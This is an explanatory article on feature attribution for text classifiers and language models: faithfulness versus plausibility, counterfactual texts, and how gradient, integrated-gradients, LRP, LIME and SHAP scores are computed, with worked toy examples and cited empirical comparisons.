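# Feature attribution for language models without counterfactual texts, and whether it is faithful

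## What does it mean to explain a prediction by scoring its words?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction for one particular input. For a text, the explanation is a list of numbers, one per word, that represent how much each word contributed to the prediction. Software usually shows these scores as a heat map, the text with a stronger colour behind words with larger scores. Researchers have built many methods for computing the scores, and two methods can give different scores for the same prediction. Researchers have long disputed whether the scores describe the model's actual computation or only appear to.

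### From a review to a prediction

The simplest setting is a text classifier, a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of restaurant reviews and edited versions of them, uses the toy example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and labels it four stars out of five. A sentiment classifier should predict that label from the text alone.

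The classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of longer words. This review becomes about nine tokens: seven words, a comma and a full stop. A rarer word may split. The tokenizer of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, turns "tasteless" into "taste" and "less". The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of several hundred numbers learned in training. Its layers combine and transform these lists and finally produce one number per label, called a logit. Logits can be any size, so a last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the five logits, from one star to five, are −1.0, 0.2, 1.5, 2.6 and 1.2. The probability of four stars is then e^2.6 / (e^−1.0 + e^0.2 + e^1.5 + e^2.6 + e^1.2), or about 0.59, and the classifier predicts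 four stars.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines an attribution as a vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ) of real numbers, in which aᵢ is the estimated importance of token i to the prediction. The scores are estimates because nobody can look up the true values. They also depend on which output is being explained. In the lobster review, "rude" presumably lowers the probability of five stars and may well raise the probability of four, so the same word can have a negative score for one label and a positive score for another.

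Methods differ in how they compute the scores. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each token's embedding. Other methods delete or mask tokens and record how the output changes. Two well-known examples, LIME and SHAP, fit a simple additive model to the outputs on many partly deleted copies of the text.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that earlier work had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

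An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Imagine a classifier that learned in training that reviews containing "but" tend to get four stars, so it takes a star off whenever "but" appears and ignores "rude". An attribution for the five-star label that gives "rude" a large negative score would satisfy almost any reader, but it is wrong about this classifier. An attribution that gives the large negative score to "but" is right, although it looks like a malfunction. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody, while a record of which words people find important would be perfectly plausible but contain no information about the model.

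An odd-looking heat map may mean that the model relies on odd words or that the attribution is bad, and the heat map alone can't show which. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also reject users' success at a task as a test, using the example of an invented system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the explanations were designed to be false.

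None of this yields a procedure for measuring faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, so they call for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Several generations of models later, there is still no agreed measure, and Sun calls faithfulness an open validation problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a chosen family of changes to the input or the model's internal state. The first condition is that the scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what those changes do to the output. The second, which poses considerable difficulty for attribution methods, is that the model's training must have covered changed inputs or states of that kind. Otherwise, its reaction to them reveals little about its ordinary behaviour.

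### What the scores are for

How faithful an attribution needs to be depends on how it will be used. A developer looking for shortcuts needs fairly little faithfulness. A shortcut is a regularity in the training data that lets a model find the right label without doing the task. For example, natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, yet Lyu and colleagues note that models do decently when given only the second sentence. If a heat map highlights a suspicious word, the developer can change the word and run the model again to see whether the prediction changes, so a false lead only wastes some time.

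An auditor who wants to clear a model of bias is in a worse position, because the evidence is a low score on "she" or "Muslim", and a low score doesn't prompt a second look. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and others deliberately trained a model to put minimal attention on words such as "he" and "she" while it still used gender in its predictions. Attention is an internal weighting of tokens that many people read as an explanation. The stakes are higher when the explanation reaches someone with power over other people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026)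 starts from the premise that in legal settings the reason for a prediction matters as much as its correctness.

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution scores can reveal bias in hate-speech detection, using BERT-type classifiers and newer generative models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 series. For each online comment, they took the largest absolute score on any word naming a social group. They then swapped that word for the names of other groups and measured how much the model's predicted probability changed. The better of the 16 attribution method variants tracked this change well, so their high scores flagged biased predictions. The same scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

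They also found that a method's performance on standard faithfulness tests did not determine how well it caught bias. Similarly, Sun reports that when models answer from a supplied document, token scores with high measured faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of whether the model had used the document. The tests may measure faithfulness badly, or usefulness may also depend on something else. We can't tell which from these two results.

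### Three altered reviews

Wang and colleagues could check their scores because swapping "black" for "white" in a comment usually leaves a normal comment. Most properties of a text do not come out so cleanly. Suppose the question is how much the complaint about the service affected the classifier's output on the lobster review. Three altered versions look like reasonable things to compare it with:

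| Altered text | What changed | Counterfactual text? |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster and decor, but ▢ waiter. | A mask hides one word | No |
| Excellent lobster and decor. | The writer gives no opinion of the service | Yes |
| Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | The writer praises the service | Yes |

A counterfactual text is the text the writer would have produced had one thing been different and everything else the same. The two fluent versions, both from Abraham and colleagues, are attempts at such a text. The masked version does not qualify, because no diner would write it. Masking also fails to remove the complaint. The review still mentions the waiter, and "but" after two compliments still signals bad news, so a capable model could guess most of what the mask hides. A classifier trained only on whole reviews has never had to handle such a string, so the training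 condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is not met either.

Masking a word also poses a hypothetical, and the literature uses "counterfactual" loosely enough to cause confusion. Lyu and colleagues classify deletion, masking, LIME and SHAP as "counterfactual intervention". Abraham and colleagues give a causal interpretation to Integrated Gradients, a gradient method that compares the input with an empty baseline, because they consider the baseline a counterfactual input. In this broad sense, attribution methods routinely use counterfactuals. They change the string, or the embeddings that represent it, and measure the model's response, but they don't consider how the string came to be written. A counterfactual text starts with a change in the diner's experience or opinion and contains the words the diner would then have chosen. Only then is the model run on it.

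Deleting words can produce a good counterfactual text, as when deleting everything after "decor" gives the second version in the table. But the usual methods delete tokens without checking whether a person would write what remains, and deletion alone cannot change "rude" to "friendly".

The praising version also shows why words may be the wrong unit. Only the opinion of the service has changed, yet two words differ, because a writer who liked the waiter would not write "but". Researchers call a property of a text that people can name, such as its opinion of the food or the service, a concept. A concept may be spread over many words or have no word of its own. "We asked for the bill three times" is a complaint about service, though every word in it is neutral. A list of token scores does not include a score for the concept, and anyone who adds up the scores of "rude" and "waiter" to get one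 is guessing which tokens express it.

### The review nobody wrote

Many methods did without counterfactual texts, even if such texts are the right comparison. The usual explanation is the fundamental problem of causal inference, which goes back to a 1986 paper by the statistician Paul Holland. Suppose Y(1) is a patient's outcome with a drug and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The drug's effect on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0), but one of the two numbers is always missing because the patient either takes the drug or does not.

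The problem also applies to language models, even though anyone with access to a model can run it on as many inputs as they like, while a patient can't live through the same month twice. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) helps to locate the difficulty by separating the counterfactual text from the counterfactual prediction. Call the explained model N and the review x. Given the counterfactual text x′, computing the prediction N(x′) and the difference N(x′) − N(x) takes a fraction of a second. But we don't have x′, the review the diner would have written if the waiter had been friendly, because the diner had one evening and wrote one review.

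A counterfactual version of a seven-word toy review is fairly easy to write, but in a longer, real review it is hard to "keep everything else the same". If the diner had liked the waiter, they might have minded the noise less, or stayed for dessert and written about that. Feder and colleagues give the example of rewriting an American text as a British one. "Colors" becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the place shaped only the spelling or also the subject matter. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) points out that getting the counterfactual exactly right would require knowing the complete process that produced the text, which nobody knows for real texts.

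People can obtain only an approximate counterfactual, a text that stands in for the missing one. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) uses two kinds. In the first, a paid worker rewrites the review to praise the service while trying to leave the rest unchanged. The second is a real review by another diner who expressed the same opinions on everything except the service. Gat and colleagues add a third, in which a large language model does the rewriting. Edits cost money, and *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls even the human-written ones an imperfect proxy. Matched reviews are cheap where the opinions already have labels, but they differ from the original in wording, length and everything else the labels don't cover.

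According to Wu and colleagues, this led the designers of many explanation methods to assume they would have no counterfactual texts, so their methods don't use any. Some worked hard to avoid needing them. *CausaLM* (2020), for instance, alters the model's internal representation of a text so that nobody has to write a new one. Convenience surely played a part too, since a gradient or deletion score requires only the model and the original review.

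## How do gradient methods score words?

Gradient methods work with embeddings because an embedding, unlike a word, can change by a small amount. The explained model N receives the lobster review as a list of embeddings e₁, …, eₙ, each with 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT, and returns an output such as the four-star logit. Each of those numbers has a partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes as that number changes and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in a single pass backwards from the output through the layers. Gradient methods then turn these derivatives into one score per word.

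### Gradients, and gradients times input

The derivatives for token i form its gradient, gᵢ = ∂N/∂eᵢ, a vector with one entry per embedding dimension. A heat map needs one number per token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways to reduce the vector to a single number. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the mean averages the entries with their signs.

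Suppose each embedding had only three numbers, and the gradient was (3, −4, 1) for "rude" and (1, 1, 1) for "and". The L1 norms are 8 and 3, and the L2 norms are about 5.1 and 1.7, so "rude" scores higher on both. The means are 0 and 1, so "and" scores higher on the mean, even though the output is very sensitive to "rude", because the positive and negative values for "rude" cancel out. On BERT classifiers, Bastings and colleagues found that scoring by either norm located at least 87% of the words they had planted as shortcuts, while scoring by the mean located fewer than half.

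The gradient's norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a word pushes the output up or down. It also measures how much the output would respond to a change in the word, which differs from how much the word contributed by being there. Gradient times input addresses both problems by scoring each word with the dot product gᵢ · eᵢ, which multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results.

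The reason for multiplying comes from elementary calculus. If the embedding eᵢ changes by a small vector δ, the output changes by roughly gᵢ · δ. To remove the word, set its embedding to zero, which means δ = −eᵢ. The output then changes by roughly −gᵢ · eᵢ, and so

N(x) − N(x with eᵢ = 0) ≈ gᵢ · eᵢ.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order Taylor approximation to the effect of setting the input to zero. The approximation would be exact if the output were a linear function of the embedding. In a deep network it may be far off, because the gradient can change considerably between the word's actual embedding and zero.

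### Two words of praise, each enough alone

A toy function shows how badly the approximation can fail. Let a and b represent two words of praise, such as "excellent" and "superb", each equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is f = min(1, a + b), so either word alone raises it to its maximum of 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network of this kind to illustrate saturation, where the output is already at its maximum and more evidence cannot raise it.

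With both words present, a + b is 2. If a drops to 0.99, the sum falls to 1.99, but the output is still 1. The function is flat here, so both derivatives are 0, and multiplying them by the inputs still gives 0. Both methods therefore give zero credit to the only two words that could have produced the prediction.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The user picks a baseline input x′ to represent the absence of information, often a zero vector for every token. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and averages the gradients along the way. For a single number xᵢ in the embeddings, the score is

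IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂N(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A token's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding.

In the toy case, the baseline is a = b = 0, and the points on the line have a = b = α. The output at each point is min(1, 2α), which rises until α reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. The derivative with respect to a is therefore 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in a, 1 − 0, gives a a score of 0.5. b gets the same score, so the two add up to 1, the full output.

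That sum is no accident. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂N/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output on one side and the sum of the scores on the other:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = N(x) − N(x′).

This property is called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.5 in the toy case represents half a unit of output, whereas a raw gradient norm of 5.1 is only large or small compared with other norms.

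Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. If the path raises a from 0 to 1 before raising b, the output reaches its ceiling before b moves, so a gets 1 and b gets 0, which also adds up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, defend the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. This argument doesn't apply when the values differ. For min(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to a, while averaging over the two orders in which a and b could be raised gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

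"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses axioms such as completeness because it found no experiment that could show whether a bad result came from the explanation, the model or an unnatural test input. The axioms rule out some bad methods, but scores can satisfy all of them and still misrepresent how much each word contributed to the model's output.

### The settings behind a score

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a heat map means little unless its settings come with it. Even the toy function has a range of answers:

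| Calculation at a = b = 1 | Score of each word | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same, approximated with 5 steps | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients from baseline 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from baseline 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from baseline 0, with f converted to a probability | about 0.12 | about 0.23 |

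Software approximates the integral by averaging the derivative at a finite number of points, so the scores depend on the number of steps. With five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the derivative is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so each word scores 0.4. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, so the error is detectable, and taking more steps reduces it. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

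The baseline is harder to get right, because you can't detect a bad one by checking the sum of the scores. The usual choice for text is a zero vector. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by observing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so a zero vector can stand for a word with no importance. But they concede that it is not a valid input, whereas a black image is a valid image. Many people instead use the embedding of BERT's mask token, but that embedding is learned and may carry information of its own. In the toy case, if a mask acts like a mildly positive word worth 0.25, each score is halved. If it is worth 0.5, two masks already reach the ceiling and both scores are zero.

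The choice of baseline matters just as much for real classifiers. When Bastings and colleagues planted a single token that gave away the label in long film reviews, integrated gradients on BERT ranked it first 59% of the time with a zero baseline, 99% with the mask token and 28% with the padding token used to fill out short texts. On short film-review sentences, the padding token did best.

In the same experiments, integrated gradients from a zero baseline scored exactly the same on BERT as plain gradient times input, on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size right after looking up the embeddings, which almost completely undoes any uniform shrinking towards zero. The output then barely changes along the line from the input to the baseline until very close to the baseline, and the gradients all point in the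 same direction as the one at the input.

The last row of the table covers which output to explain, the logit or the probability. With two labels, the probability p is a sigmoid function of the logit, so its gradient is the logit's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is the same for every token, so switching from logits to probabilities cannot change the ranking by gradient or by gradient times input. But the factor varies along the path used by integrated gradients, and points where p is near 0.5 count for more, so the ranking can change. Bastings and colleagues found that the switch made a difference only for integrated gradients.

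With five labels, switching from the logit to the probability can even reverse the sign of a word's score. In the lobster review, four stars had a probability of about 0.59 and five stars about 0.145. If a slight strengthening of "excellent" raised the four-star logit at a rate of 1, the five-star logit at a rate of 4 and no others, the probability of four stars would change at a rate of 0.59 × (1 − 0.59 × 1 − 0.145 × 4), or about −0.1. "Excellent" would then count in favour of four stars if the user explains the logit and against it if the user explains the probability. Both scores would be correct because they explain different quantities.

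These settings can produce contradictory scores. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score of any token from the L2 norm, the lowest from gradient times input and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer could not tell from the three heat maps together whether the classifier has learned to react to the actor's name.

### Halfway to "rude"

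Halfway along the path, at α = 0.5 with a zero baseline, every token's vector is half its normal length. BERT has about 30,000 token embeddings, and half the vector for "rude" is not one of them. No text produces these vectors, and the classifier was not trained on anything like them. With a mask-token baseline, the midpoint is a blend of the vectors for "rude" and the mask token, which is not a token embedding either. Nearly all of the score comes from gradients at points like these.

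*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) introduced an early version of integrated gradients. It calls the points on the path "counterfactuals" in the loose sense, since no diner would have written any of them.

Later methods use a path that isn't straight. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, an interpretability research group's course page on attribution, describes one from 2024 called Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients. Its path stays close to the embeddings of actual words, and it did better than the straight line on sentiment and question-answering tasks. This removes the half-words, but the words at any one point may still not form a sentence, let alone one that differs from the review in a single opinion.

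### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it replaces the derivatives with rules for sharing out credit. It treats the output value as "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total the same. In a simple layer, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to its value, they receive 3 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues note that in simple networks, the original LRP rules give the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor.

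Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, complicate this because their attention layers multiply two computed quantities. These are the attention weights, which a softmax produces, and the values, which are vectors that carry the tokens' information. The AttnLRP rule gives half the relevance to each factor. The older CP-LRP rule treats the attention weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values.

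*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether either method can approximate leave-one-out scores, which come from removing each token in turn, with less computation. It identifies two problems. The first is that the halving rule can give different scores for the same function, depending on how the software arranges the calculation. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the relevance scores of the three numbers are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. The paper tests for this effect in two small trained attention networks without a softmax, which compute the same function in a different order. The AttnLRP scores from the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while the integrated-gradients scores were identical.

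The softmax causes the other problem. It assigns attention weights even when no token deserves special attention, so the relevance that flows through it partly reflects these default weights. The rule for passing relevance back through the softmax is also a linear approximation, which can miss the large effect of removing a token. When BERT classified short sentences from film reviews, AttnLRP scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax. Bypassing the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers.

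The evidence that the softmax causes the problem is suggestive at best. CP-LRP also avoids halving relevance between weights and values, so the comparison changes two things at once, and on longer film reviews the gap nearly disappeared (0.25 against 0.26). Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. In the toy function, it gives both words of praise a score of 0 because removing either leaves the other. The near-zero correlations that You and colleagues report for integrated gradients on both datasets therefore show that it disagrees with leave-one-out, but not that integrated gradients is wrong.

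LRP can also estimate how much a language model's internal components matter to an output. *RelP* (2025) applies LRP's rules this way and reports more faithful estimates than a comparable gradient approximation, using similar compute. Its rule for attention holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does.

### What speaks for gradients

Gradient methods are faster than deleting tokens one at a time. Deleting each token of a 500-token review in turn takes 500 runs of the model, but a single forward and backward pass gives gradients for all of them. The number of steps in integrated gradients doesn't depend on the review's length either. The time saved grows with the size of the model, which helps to explain why researchers still develop such methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), for example, introduces one that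 combines gradients with attention to score how much the input contributed to each generated token.

Gradient methods can also score neurons or whole layers, because derivatives can be computed with respect to internal states as well as embeddings. Deleting words does not score these components directly.

The scores have also led to discoveries. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores although they had different neighbours. They then found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds, so the network could not distinguish those atoms. In a question classifier, the scores identified "charles" as a trigger for classifying a question as yes-or-no. The molecule case is better evidence of faithfulness because anyone could confirm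 the flaw by inspecting the architecture.

### A causal reading, and its limits

Wu and colleagues note that most attribution methods have no causal interpretation, but they count integrated gradients among the exceptions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains why. A partial derivative is the change in the output from raising a single number by a tiny amount ε, divided by ε. Raising one number while holding the rest fixed is an intervention, and the resulting change in the output is a causal effect in the ordinary sense. Integrated gradients averages these effects along the path and multiplies the average by the distance between baseline and input.

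Sarpong and Commey seem to contradict this. They hold that gradient methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that people rarely state these assumptions. The two positions concern different causes. Changing an embedding has a causal effect on the network's output, and measuring that effect requires no assumptions about diners. Whether a diner's opinion of the waiter affects the output is a separate question, because that opinion influences several words at once.

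The straight path leaves out this influence. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) observe that integrated gradients treats the input features as independent, so a feature gets no credit for its effects through other features. They adjust the path to follow a known causal graph of the features. In simulated gene-expression data, this was better at identifying the genes that drive the activity of the rest. The adjustment is hard to apply to reviews because the diner's opinion, which is not one of the inputs, caused both "rude" and "but".

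Even within the network, a single score does not fully describe what a component computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives the example of a small network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One neuron holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Both receive a score of 7, although they compute different parts of the sum.

The causal reading is strongest when the baseline is a real alternative. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that if the baseline is the network's state on another input, completeness makes the scores add up to the exact effect of swapping that state in. The same holds for whole texts. Suppose the baseline for the lobster review is its praising version, "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The two texts happen to line up word for word and differ only at "but" and "rude". For every other word xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the word scores 0, and the scores of "but" and "rude"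 add up to the effect on the output of replacing "and friendly" with "but rude". *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves the corresponding result for medical data, where a perfect baseline would be the same patient without the disease. It also shows that the closer an approximate baseline is to the perfect one, the smaller the possible error in the scores.

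But this requires the counterfactual text, which gradient methods are meant to avoid. With that text, one can run the model on both reviews and subtract the outputs, without using gradients. Integrated gradients would only divide the effect between "but" and "rude", and that division would still depend on how the model responds to vectors partway between "rude" and "friendly".

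## How do deletion and masking methods score words?

Deletion and masking methods remove some of a text's words, run the explained model on what is left and compare the outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods follow this recipe and differ in how they remove features, which output they measure and how they turn changes in that output into scores. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP can give a word three different scores even when they remove words in the same way and measure the same output, because they calculate scores from the changes differently.

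### One word at a time

Leave-one-out deletes a word, runs the model, puts the word back and moves on to the next. The score of word i is

N(x) − N(x without word i).

The lobster review has seven words, so this takes eight runs of the model, one on the full review and one per deletion.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the method to sentiment classifiers, scoring each word by the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Some words got negative scores, which means the classifier did better without them. One of the most negative was "skip", in a favourable film review that advised readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". A developer can use such a score to find a specific error, in this case that the network counts "skip" as criticism regardless of what readers are told to skip.

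Leave-one-out scores can mislead when words are redundant. In the toy function min(1, a + b), a and b are each 1 if a particular word of praise is present and 0 if it is deleted. With both words present, each scores 0, because deleting either one leaves the output at 1. These scores correctly measure the effect of deleting each word alone, but it would be wrong to conclude that the two words don't matter, because deleting both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

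### LIME fits a straight line

LIME deletes several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a copy of the text as a list z of ones and zeros that records which words are still there. LIME makes many copies, each time drawing at random how many words to delete and then which ones, and runs the model on every copy. It then looks for the linear function

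g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d

that best predicts the outputs, by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors

Σₖ πₖ (N(zₖ) − g(zₖ))².

The coefficient βᵢ is the score of word i. Copies closer to the original get a larger weight πₖ, because the line only has to describe the model's behaviour near this one text.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the software does by default. It makes 5,000 copies. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word together, so a review that contains "good" three times has a single score for "good". The weight depends only on t, the fraction of distinct words deleted:

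π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²), with ν = 0.25.

A copy of the lobster review therefore has a weight of about 0.96 if one word is missing and about 0.05 if only one word is left.

The toy function has four on/off combinations. The output is 0 with neither word and 1 in the other three cases. If all four are weighted equally, the best-fitting line is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, so each word scores 0.5. For "excellent", this is the difference between the average output over the two texts with the word, which is 1, and over the two without it, which is 0.5. The line fits poorly, predicting 1.25 for the full text, where the output is 1, and 0.25 for the empty one, where the output is 0.

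The result also depends on the weights. If the copy without either word has almost no weight, the remaining three copies all have an output of 1, so the best line is flat and both words score 0, as in leave-one-out. The effect is milder in a long review, where both words can be removed while most of the text remains. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas then give each word a score of a little under 0.4 with the default ν, and about 0.5 when ν is very large. They know of no principled way to choose ν. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score when ν was near 0.1 and a positive one when it was above 0.2.

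LIME works well on simple models. For example, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if a model only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all others 0, given enough altered copies of the text. There is no such guarantee for complicated models. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear approximation, and suggest telling the user how well the approximation fits.

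### Shapley values average over every order

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here the words are the members and the model's output is what they earn. Imagine building the review up from nothing by adding its words in a random order, each in its proper place, and writing down how much the output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

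φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. Here n is the number of words, and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Two words of praise can be added in two orders. Whichever word comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each word averages 0.5 across the two orders. The two scores add up to the full change in output, a property called completeness that Shapley values share with integrated gradients. *TracLLM* (2025) extends the example to long prompts, where each of several passages has a Shapley value above zero if any one of them would be enough to produce the answer.

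The equally weighted line also gave 0.5, but only because there were two words. With a third word of praise, the function becomes min(1, a + b + c) and the Shapley values are 1/3 each. "Excellent" changes the output in only one of the four combinations of the other two words, so the linear fit gives it 1/4, and its three scores add up to 0.75 although the output rises by 1.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP with a proof that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the change in output. A feature that is absent from the input must score 0. And if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score must not fall. LIME with its usual weights violates at least one of these. But Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that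 turn LIME's regression into a way of computing Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of the n words has the weight

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the line to be exactly right on both. In the lobster review, a copy with one word left counts as much as a copy with six, and ten times as much as a copy with three. LIME's default nearly ignores the one-word copies that SHAP weights so heavily.

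### Sampling makes SHAP affordable, at a price

Exact Shapley values for the lobster review require 2⁷ = 128 runs of the model. For a review with 500 words, the number of runs has 151 digits, so in practice software estimates the values. One way is to average the changes over a few dozen random orders, which takes about one run per word for each order. KernelSHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee built on their weights, instead samples partly deleted copies and computes all the scores with one regression.

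Both estimates depend on the random draw. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained the same BERT predictions on Yelp restaurant reviews several times, changing only the random seed:

| Estimate | Rank correlation between two runs | Words shared by the two top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 copies | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
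| KernelSHAP, 2,000 copies | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 copies | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

Researchers commonly use between 25 and 2,000 copies. With 200 copies, two heat maps of the same prediction by the same model shared about one of their top five words, so most of what a reader would notice was sampling noise. Agreement was worse for longer texts. The timings come from older software on a small model, but better hardware does not reduce the number of runs, and each run of a large model takes far more computation than one of BERT.

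Yang and colleagues' remedy is to carefully compute Shapley values for about 5,000 texts and train a second model to predict them. The second model takes less than 50 milliseconds per review and returns the same scores every time. It never runs the explained model on copies of the new review with words deleted, so its scores are predictions of Shapley values that were not computed for that review.

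A cruder way to reduce the number of runs is to delete whole phrases. If the lobster review consists of three phrases, this takes 8 runs instead of 128. *Reversing Causal Assumptions* (Kaeberlein and Alikanhi, 2025) deleted phrases from American football fans' comments, after training a classifier to sort the comments by whether the fan's team was winning. The phrases were also informative. "Game" had a score of −0.006 towards winning, while "bad game" had −0.022.

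### "Not bad"

A phrase can have a different score from its words, which is a problem for any method that gives one number per word. Negation is the clearest case. Suppose a sentiment model's output for a film review is 0 with neither "not" nor "bad", −1 with only "bad", 0 with only "not", and 0.5 with "not bad".

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 1.5 and "bad" a score of 0.5. The score for "bad" is positive because deleting it leaves only a neutral "not". In the Shapley calculation, "bad" lowers the output by 1 if it is added first and raises it by 0.5 if it is added after "not", which averages to −0.25. "Not" averages 0.75. The equally weighted line gives the same two scores as Shapley. The score for "bad" is therefore positive under leave-one-out and negative under the other two methods, although none of the calculations contains an error.

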